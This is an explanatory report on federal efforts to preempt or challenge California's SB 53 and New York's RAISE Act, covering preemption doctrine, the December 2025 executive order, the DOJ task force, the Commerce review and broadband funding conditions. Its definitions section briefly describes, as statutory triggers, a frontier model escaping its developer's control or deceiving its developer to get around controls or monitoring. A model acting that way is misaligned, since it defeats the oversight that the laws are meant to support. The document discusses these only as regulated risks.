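# Federal preemption pressure and litigation against California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

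## The two state laws and the ways federal law can override them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, and the RAISE Act, short for the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, followed within three months. Both require large AI companies to publish how they guard against catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents to a state office. Neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

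SB 53 passed the California Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (the executive order), which directed federal agencies to work against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. How much the federal effort can affect the two laws depends on what they require and on the few ways a state statute can lose its force.

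### Who must comply

The two laws share two thresholds, one for computing used in training and one for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that shape a model's behavior. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Large frontier developers, which have the heaviest duties, are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, contains nearly identical definitions.

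New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by computation. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Both laws focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;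 or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Bias, misinformation and ordinary product defects fall outside the definition unless they lead to harm of this kind and size.

Developers must report only four kinds of incident. Two are theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, and the only one that requires no injury or damage, occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

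### What the laws require

The table follows the two statutes, with the RAISE Act as amended.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | No territorial clause | Only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers write, publish and follow one; they review it yearly and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic |
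| Transparency report | All frontier developers publish one by the time they release a new or substantially modified model; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | Same |
| Risk from internal use | Large frontier developers send a summary of any assessment to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify | Same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule |
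| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts enough for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | Disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs |
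| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks; anonymous internal channel at large frontier developers | No provision |
| Exemptions | None for universities | Academic research at accredited New York colleges; the Empire AI research consortium |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
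| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure statements |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws center on the framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risk from models it uses only in-house. The company sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but once it has published them, failing to follow them is a violation that can bring a penalty. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this design in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

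Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. Both laws therefore require some public disclosure and some confidential reporting, a distinction that matters for the First Amendment argument against them.

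The million-dollar penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, although frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still provide transparency reports and incident reports. The codified California text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* includes this limit and allows only the state Attorney General to sue for the penalty. California employees who suffer retaliation can sue separately under the whistleblower provisions.

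*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as close to California's law in many respects and different in a few important ones. Lawyers mention the 72-hour deadline most, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) treats it as evidence that New York has created yet another separate state standard. The registration rule may matter as much. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The burden is small because the statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners, but California has no comparable condition for doing business. New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, while California's Department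 of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions for the legislature to enact.

### Clauses that make room for federal law

SB 53 has four provisions that defer to federal law or borrow from it. Under the most direct one, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Preemption means that valid federal law displaces state law. The RAISE Act has no such provision, but this makes little difference because federal law can preempt a state statute whether or not the statute mentions preemption.

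A neighboring clause in SB 53 goes further, making the act inapplicable where it "strictly conflicts" with what a frontier developer has agreed to in a federal contract. In principle, a federal agency that buys AI services could write terms that exempt that supplier from one of SB 53's duties. The word "strictly" suggests a high bar, perhaps a contract term the company could not follow without breaking SB 53. New York enacted no similar clause.

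Both laws allow a federal standard to replace the state's for incident reporting. The state office may, but need not, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Nonbinding guidance could qualify. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with the state's by meeting the federal one. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates state law, so the state can still punish it. New York also requires the developer to send the state office a copy of each federal report at the same time. The substitution covers only incident reports, so state requirements for frameworks and transparency reports still apply.

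California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's key definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. Its recommendations must align with definitions in federal law or regulation where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress set its own threshold for frontier models, it could therefore lead California to change its threshold without preempting the state law.

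### How a federal statute or regulation displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Courts derive the doctrine of preemption from that clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides the doctrine into express and implied preemption and describes Congress's purpose as the test for both.

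Express preemption, the simple case, occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a given subject. Courts then interpret how broadly the wording applies. Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects some kinds of state law. A common compromise is floor preemption, in which a federal minimum displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. If federal law set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, for instance, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules.

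In implied preemption, courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose that it displaces state law. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. The Supreme Court has found this in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company may succeed in arguing that it cannot obey both laws even if it could have avoided the conflict by withdrawing its product from sale.

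Both state laws let a company redact whatever federal law requires it to withhold. This would remove much of the direct conflict between the duty to publish and a federal rule that barred developers from publishing certain details of their risk assessments. An obstacle argument is more promising for a challenger, and the law firm Ropes & Gray considers it the theory most likely to arise from the executive order. However, that argument requires a federal law that the state laws obstruct, and by December 2026 Congress had enacted no general statute on the safety of frontier models.

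If a federal law is ambiguous, the presumption against preemption may give the states some help. Under this rule of interpretation, courts do not read a federal statute as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress made that purpose clear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safety laws, so they have a fair claim to the presumption. But the Supreme Court has applied it in some cases and ignored it in others, and a 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply to express preemption clauses.

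A federal regulation can also preempt state law. The agency does not need a new act of Congress for each regulation, but Congress must already have given it power over the subject. An agency with authority over telephone networks, for example, cannot displace a state's AI reporting rules merely by declaring that it wants a national standard; it needs a statute that covers AI reporting.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

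An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that such an order can announce policy and direct federal officials, but that the President generally cannot preempt state law alone, and that the AI order does not claim to. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supports this reading. It commits the administration to act with Congress on a national standard and describes its own measures as steps to take "until such a national standard exists". That wording makes it harder to argue in court that a federal standard already displaces state law.

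The Supreme Court rejected a stronger claim of presidential power in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled in 2004 that the United States violated a treaty in the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, and that American courts must review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the ruling, but Texas refused to set aside its limits on repeated petitions from prisoners. The Supreme Court held that neither the international ruling nor the memorandum was directly enforceable federal law that could preempt those limits. Bush could cite a treaty obligation, whereas the executive order on AI rests on no treaty and cites no statute that lets a President cancel state laws.

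The order can still put pressure on a state indirectly. Federal officials can sue, withhold some grants, or propose regulations under powers they already have. The order does not add to those powers, so each action needs its own legal basis.

### Constitutional challenges and the role of the courts

A court can also strike down a state law for violating the Constitution, even if no federal statute or regulation applies. Two constitutional arguments come up repeatedly against AI laws.

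The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule that courts have drawn from Congress's power over trade between the states. It bars a state from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has not acted. Laws that favor local businesses are the most likely to violate it, and each of the two state laws applies the same thresholds to companies from any state.

The First Amendment restricts compelled speech, which is speech the government requires of a private party, much as it restricts censorship. The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports are the obvious targets for a challenge on this ground. The outcome would depend heavily on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demands. A court could apply strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny, or the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual commercial disclosures, named after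 a 1985 Supreme Court case.

Ropes & Gray stresses that, despite these arguments, companies must keep obeying a state law until a court invalidates it. A company can wait for the state to seek a penalty and raise preemption as a defense, or it can sue first. If it sues first, it must show a credible threat of enforcement, and it must sue the official who enforces the law because the Constitution generally protects states from private suits in federal court. Another state could sue if it could show a concrete injury of its own. The federal government can sue a state directly because state immunity doesn't block its suits, and it can file arguments in support of anyone else's suit. To bring its own suit, it also needs a real injury. Courts have usually been generous in finding one, but Ropes & Gray expects closer scrutiny here because the executive order concedes that no national standard exists.

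Lawsuits take years, so much of the dispute is over whether the court will grant a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement of a law while the case is decided. The challenger usually has to show that it will probably win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. An injunction can also block only part of a law. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain severability clauses, which keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, so a company could overturn the requirement to publish transparency reports and still have to file incident reports.

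### Timeline, September 2025 to December 2026

- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as a new baseline for transparency in frontier AI.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the executive order.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the original RAISE Act.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **9 January 2026:** The Justice Department creates its AI Litigation Task Force (the task force). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog sees in it a plan to challenge state laws in court rather than through Congress.
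- **11 March 2026:** The Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws (the Commerce review) falls due.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House issues a legislative framework that urges Congress to adopt national AI rules. It does not itself change the law, as Morgan Lewis notes in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
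- **June 2026:** A bipartisan House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state rules aimed at AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).
- **6 July 2026:** Illinois becomes the third state with a frontier AI law. Its version adds mandatory independent audits, which Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, found in no other American jurisdiction.
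- **December 2026:** SB 53 nears the end of its first year in force, with the RAISE Act due to start on 1 January 2027.

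## The executive order's task force and review of state laws

Executive Order 14365 has nine sections, and two of them matter most to California and New York. Section 3 created the task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Section 4 ordered the Commerce Department to review state AI laws, identify the "onerous" ones and pick out candidates for a lawsuit. Other parts of the order depend on Commerce's list. A state with a law on it would lose some broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would start considering a national disclosure standard only after Commerce published the list. The Justice Department set up the task force on time. Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March 2026, and no published list was known by December.

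### The administration's case

Trump opens the order, as printed in the Federal Register, by describing a race with foreign adversaries for supremacy in AI. He writes that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win it, and that the states are getting in the way. He says their separate rules create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also accuses states of making companies build ideological bias into their models. His example is Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he thinks may force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Finally, he argues that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders and so intrude on interstate commerce.

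The president proposes that Congress set a single, light national standard. In the meantime, the administration is using the task force and the Commerce Department's review to address the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

According to a White House fact sheet summarized in HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, there are more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Most such bills never become law. Two Republican members of Congress who support the order said that states enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. However, politicians in both parties objected to the order, as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* noted.

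The argument about start-ups fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly. Both laws place their heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues, and even the lighter duties apply only to companies that train frontier models. A start-up that only uses another company's model in its product has no duties under either law. The complaint about ideological bias applies to neither law, since neither deals with discrimination.

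The patchwork argument is stronger, because the two states set different deadlines for incident reports and only New York requires registration. Companies can reduce the problem by building one compliance system for every state. Bryan McGowan of the accounting firm KPMG said in S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) that most large companies already do this, working from international standards instead of individual state laws. But he was talking about large companies in general, and those with a shared system must still meet each state's deadlines and use its forms.

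The complaint about regulating beyond state borders also has some basis, since both laws apply to developers based in other states. Many state product laws also apply to out-of-state companies, and that alone doesn't make them unconstitutional.

### Why the order names only Colorado

Colorado's is the only state law that the order names or describes. A draft leaked in November 2025 also attacked SB 53, according to Bullock. It dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation and blamed laws like SB 53 on people using fear to bring about "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it regulates. The signed version omitted all of this.

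Bullock read the deletion as a small concession to people worried about AI safety. He still expected federal officials to target SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but lowered his estimate from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The RAISE Act's absence from the order is less significant because Hochul did not sign the act until eight days later.

Colorado has since repealed the law that Trump's order singled out as its only example, according to a July report, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). SB 53 remains in force.

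### The task force

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up the task force. Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, did so on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in a memo to all department employees. The memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes the Attorney General or a designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair. The other members come from the staffs of the deputy and associate attorneys general, the Civil Division, which handles most of the government's non-criminal cases, and the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government in the Supreme Court. The Attorney General can add people from any other part of the department.

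All the task force's members come from within the Justice Department, but it must consult "from time to time" with four of the President's aides about which state laws to challenge: the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the assistant for science and technology, the assistant for economic policy, and the White House Counsel. Commerce must consult the same four about its review. The White House can therefore influence both which laws Commerce lists and which laws the task force challenges in court.

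The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the administration's policy. That policy, set out in one sentence in section 2, is that the United States should keep and extend its global dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Almost any state rule with a compliance cost could count as inconsistent with it.

But a state law can be inconsistent with the policy and still be legal, and a court will consider only whether it is legal. Under the order and the memo, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The last ground easily covers First Amendment claims, which are not named among the grounds.

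Preemption by existing federal regulations looks like a weak ground for challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Bullock doubted that it would apply to many of the laws the administration dislikes unless federal agencies issued significant new AI rules. A company facing real costs from a preempted state law could sue without the Justice Department's help, he noted, and as of December 2025 he knew of none that had sued over the best-known state laws. He also did not expect the catch-all ground to yield a decisive argument that everyone else had missed. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, describes the government's theories as powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in practice.

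The January memo identifies no state law as a target and sets no timetable. When S&P Global asked about the task force's plans in March, the Department of Justice pointed to the memo and declined to say more. In August 2026, the department's *Select Publications*, a list of documents from the Attorney General's office, included the memo but no later one about the task force.

The people in charge have changed. By December 2026, the officials leading the task force under the memo were Attorney General Todd Blanche and Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward Jr. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) identifies Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the White House "AI czar," a title David Sacks held when Trump signed the order. It is unclear whether Clayton also took over the advisory post that the order mentions.

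The Department of Justice now has a second AI task force, in addition to the AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department formed the new group in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. This appears to be the body that the department calls the Super Intelligence Task Force. The name follows a September order in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). On 3 December, the department announced guidance, prepared with the Super Intelligence Task Force, on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programs (Department of Justice, 2026). The announcement concerns misconduct by companies. It does not mention state laws or suggest that the new group has replaced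 the AI Litigation Task Force.

### What Commerce had to publish

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the administration's policy, as well as laws that Commerce thought the task force should consider challenging.

The laws labeled onerous can differ from those referred to the Justice Department. A costly but legal state rule, for example, would be onerous but a poor candidate for a lawsuit. The onerous label triggers the order's restriction on broadband money, while a referral only sends the law to the department's lawyers.

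The order does not define "onerous", so Commerce has a lot of discretion. It has less over two kinds of law that the evaluation must identify "at a minimum":

- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs"
- laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution

Commerce may also name state laws that promote innovation, though the order provides no reward for states whose laws are named.

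### From Commerce to Justice

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the task force must wait for Commerce. In both *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* and *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts describes a process in which Commerce must identify a state law and refer it before Justice can act.

Section 3 of the executive order tells the task force to challenge state laws "including, if appropriate", those that Commerce identifies. "Including" means the task force can pick other laws, and "if appropriate" means it can turn down Commerce's suggestions. Bondi's memo does not mention the Commerce review.

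In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. The Commerce Department's list of state laws was then about six weeks overdue and did not exist. The missing review therefore gives California and New York no protection from a federal lawsuit. It does delay the parts of the order that need a list, such as the broadband restriction. Agencies can partly work around the delay when they consider conditions on other discretionary grants, because the order lets them look at laws the task force has challenged as well as laws Commerce has flagged.

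### The exceptions

The exemption for state child safety laws that news reports often mention appears only in section 8 of the order, where Trump asks his advisers for a legislative proposal to put to Congress. That proposal may not seek to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of computing and data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The section allows other topics to be added to this list.

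None of this binds the task force or Commerce. Bullock noticed this in December 2025 and thought the child safety exception mattered mainly as a sign of what the administration wanted. He also doubted that officials could leave all child safety laws alone, because the category is so vague that states could recast many other AI laws to fit it.

Even if the exceptions applied to the whole order, they would do little to protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk from frontier models, a topic the exceptions do not cover.

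### The two laws against Commerce's criteria

Commerce's two mandatory criteria produce very different results for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The table covers each main duty separately. Its last column reflects the fact that, under First Amendment law, a company usually has a stronger case against having to publish its opinions than against having to report plain facts.

| Duty | Makes a model alter truthful outputs? | Compels disclosure that may be unconstitutional? |
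|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No. The company picks its own safeguards, then has to keep to them | The most exposed duty: the framework is public and full of judgments about risk |
| Publish a transparency report | No | Exposed, mainly where large frontier developers must summarize their risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Less exposed: the summaries contain judgments, but they are confidential |
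| Report serious incidents | No | Less exposed: the reports are confidential and mostly factual |
| Warn an authority of imminent danger to life | No | Hard to attack, given the emergency |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No. The rule governs what the company says | Outside the criterion: the rule restricts speech and compels none |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee (New York only) | No | Hard to attack: names, addresses and major owners |
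| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | No | Barely relevant: the main duties are to refrain from retaliation and run an internal channel |

No duty in either law directly meets the first criterion, because neither state tells a company what its model may or may not say. The closest is the duty to follow the framework. If a company's framework promises that its model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the company drops the refusal without changing the framework, the state can seek a penalty. Someone could argue that the state is then suppressing a truthful answer. But the company wrote the promise and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it would be a stretch to call this a state requirement to alter outputs.

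Manatt nevertheless expected the task force to try something like it. The firm predicted that the Justice Department would argue that a model's outputs are protected speech and that state-required guardrails restrict their content, with Colorado's law and SB 53 both possible targets. The theory suits a law that dictates how a model must treat different groups of people, but it fits SB 53 much less well because that law lets developers choose their guardrails.

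The second criterion is the main danger for both laws, since they mostly require disclosure. The danger depends largely on how Commerce reads the word "may". On a loose reading, Commerce must flag any law that could turn out to compel an unconstitutional disclosure. Both laws would then qualify almost automatically, because a court could object to some part of the framework or the transparency report. On a stricter reading, Commerce would first have to conclude that a particular disclosure does violate the Constitution, which would require taking a position on the disputed question of what level of scrutiny applies.

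A listing would be one federal department's opinion. It would not change any company's duties, and a judge would not have to accept it.

Commerce could also skip both criteria and simply call the laws onerous, though that would be easier to argue about the RAISE Act than about SB 53. Bullock describes SB 53 as a light law that requires safety protocols of a kind every frontier developer already writes and publishes. The RAISE Act requires nearly the same protocols but adds the 72-hour deadline, the registration requirement and an office that can write new rules.

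### The Evans-Langworthy letter

Two Republican members of Congress also asked Commerce to review the RAISE Act, but not SB 53. Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to Lutnick on 19 February 2026, three weeks before Commerce's deadline, and sent a copy to Bondi. The other two measures in their letter, Evans (2026), are Colorado's AI law and a New York City ordinance that makes employers test hiring software for bias.

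They write that the RAISE Act imposes annual audits, incident reporting and broad liability, and that critics say it slows innovation by regulating models before release. They object most to its reach. Because the act covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York, they call the state a "de facto national regulator" and raise concerns under the Commerce Clause.

Some of this is wrong about the current law. The amended RAISE Act requires no audits, and its liability is limited to capped civil penalties. The mistake may have come from the letter's sources on the act, which all date from before Hochul signed it and include an earlier version of the bill. The two men could not have known the final amendments, which were not yet law when they wrote, but their letter did not reflect the version Hochul had signed in December either.

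The complaint about reach is based on real wording, which the amended act keeps, but that wording limits the act by excluding models with no connection to New York. SB 53 has no such clause. The letter never mentions SB 53, probably because its writers were addressing their own states' laws, so the omission doesn't show that they approve of California's law.

The order raises interstate commerce as a ground for lawsuits by the task force, while Commerce's two mandatory criteria concern truthful outputs and compelled disclosure. Evans and Langworthy's letter, however, said that Trump had told Commerce to look at the effect of state laws on interstate commerce. Their main objection to the RAISE Act would fit better under the general heading of "onerous", or as a reason for a referral to Justice.

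In a statement from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, both men framed the issue as competition with China and called for a consistent national approach. S&P Global reported the letter two weeks later. Ryan Thompson of Hogan Lovells, a lawyer it interviewed, pointed to different laws. He thought Colorado's AI law and an Illinois law on biometric data were among the most likely to face scrutiny.

### What became of the Commerce review

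On 5 March 2026, S&P Global still expected Commerce to publish its review by 11 March, but the department did not do so. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had neither completed the review nor announced it publicly, and had not answered a request for comment. A White House official promised more progress "in the weeks and months ahead". Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom wrote in a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that the review had still not appeared and that the delay had left the FCC in limbo.

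That is the latest direct report on the review, and no Commerce document has surfaced since. Most likely, then, the review is still unpublished in December 2026, almost nine months late, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act is on any official list of onerous laws.

Several wikis and automated news pages give a different account. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, for example, says Commerce published its review on 11 March and named SB 53, the RAISE Act, Colorado's law and a California law on training data. Axios and Jung, writing weeks and months after that date, contradict this.

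Commerce has not explained the delay. Axios partly blamed the missed deadlines on the difficulty of the work, since agencies had little time to write new policies that would hold up in court. That seems plausible for Commerce's review, which requires deciding which disclosure laws are unconstitutional. Jung thought the administration had changed strategy, turning from the agencies to Congress after the White House issued its legislative framework in March.

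Disagreement within the administration may also have contributed, at least later in the year. In October, Curi described a White House group on super intelligence that had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had encouraged some oversight of AI models, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of new rules. A list that condemned state safety laws would have been awkward for officials who wanted more oversight, though no one has reported that they held it back.

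Nobody outside the government can use the order to force Commerce to publish, because under section 9 the order creates no rights enforceable in court. But the assignment did not lapse with the deadline, and Commerce could still issue a list at any time. If it does, it will have to judge the amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed 16 days after the review was due, instead of the version it would have judged in March.

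## Broadband money and agency claims of preemption

Trump's executive order also gave three agencies tasks that require no lawsuit or new legislation. It directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband grants to states with onerous AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when the statute it enforces overrides state AI laws. It directed the FCC, which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. By December 2026, the FTC had published a proposal, but Commerce had announced no AI condition on its grants and the FCC had not opened a proceeding on the standard.

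### The leftover broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program and allocated the states their shares in June 2023. Money left over after building networks is called BEAD non-deployment funds. Under the original rules, states could spend it on things such as job training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

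The remainder grew in 2025, when NTIA made the states run a new round of bidding that favored the cheapest technology instead of fiber. NTIA also withdrew its approval of all non-deployment spending, which left about $21 billion, half of the program, with no approved use. The restructuring may be legally vulnerable. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) discusses an opinion from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, and warns investors that NTIA still had to submit the change to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Cooley thought the AI condition added to the risk of disruption.

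California's full BEAD allocation is $1.86 billion, according to Ars Technica's *Trump admin warns states*, and in November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion of it for building networks. California could lose roughly the remaining $460 million under the AI condition. New York has less at stake than many smaller states. NTIA allocated the state about $665 million in 2023, and the non-deployment share is only what remains after network building.

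### Guidance still missing

Section 5 of the order gave NTIA until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy notice on the remaining money. According to the Federal Register text, the notice must make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Commerce identifies the onerous laws in its review, so the condition cannot apply to any state until the department publishes a list. Trump also did not specify how a state could regain eligibility, so NTIA would have to decide whether the state must repeal its law or could promise not to enforce it.

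On 6 March, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, announced that the notice would be late. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that she wanted time to review many comments and to hear from state broadband officials, who were meeting in Washington the following week. She did not mention the Commerce review, due the same day, although NTIA needed it to name the ineligible states.

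Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that the money would still go to the states and not return to the Treasury, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026). In April he said the department hoped to finish the guidance within two months. At a House hearing on 30 June, Roth promised the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

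On 3 September NTIA issued a notice, but it covered only network building. It lets states hold another round of bidding for homes and businesses that the first round missed. Other uses of the money, known as non-deployment uses, must wait for "subsequent guidance", which Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) took to mean that some funds would be left over. The next day NTIA said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting on 30 September, when *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported new pressure from the Senate. No guidance on non-deployment uses is known to have appeared since.

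The September notice weakens the AI condition because the order denies states only non-deployment funds, so the condition doesn't apply to money that goes into the new round. A policy institute at New York Law School gave StateScoop an early estimate that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion might be available for the round. If states spent that much, $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion would remain for everything else. The institute stressed that its figures could change a great deal.

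Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that Roth wants to use some of the remaining money to modernize 911 call centers, and that nobody yet knew how Commerce would enforce the AI condition. The delay also makes the condition a weak threat for now, because states without AI laws are waiting for their money too.

### Is the funding condition legal?

The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it upheld a statute that withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said that federal spending must serve the general welfare, and that conditions must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the federal interest in the program, and not require a state to violate the Constitution. It also warned that a financial inducement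 could be strong enough to become coercion.

The Supreme Court found such coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion risked losing all of its existing federal Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget.

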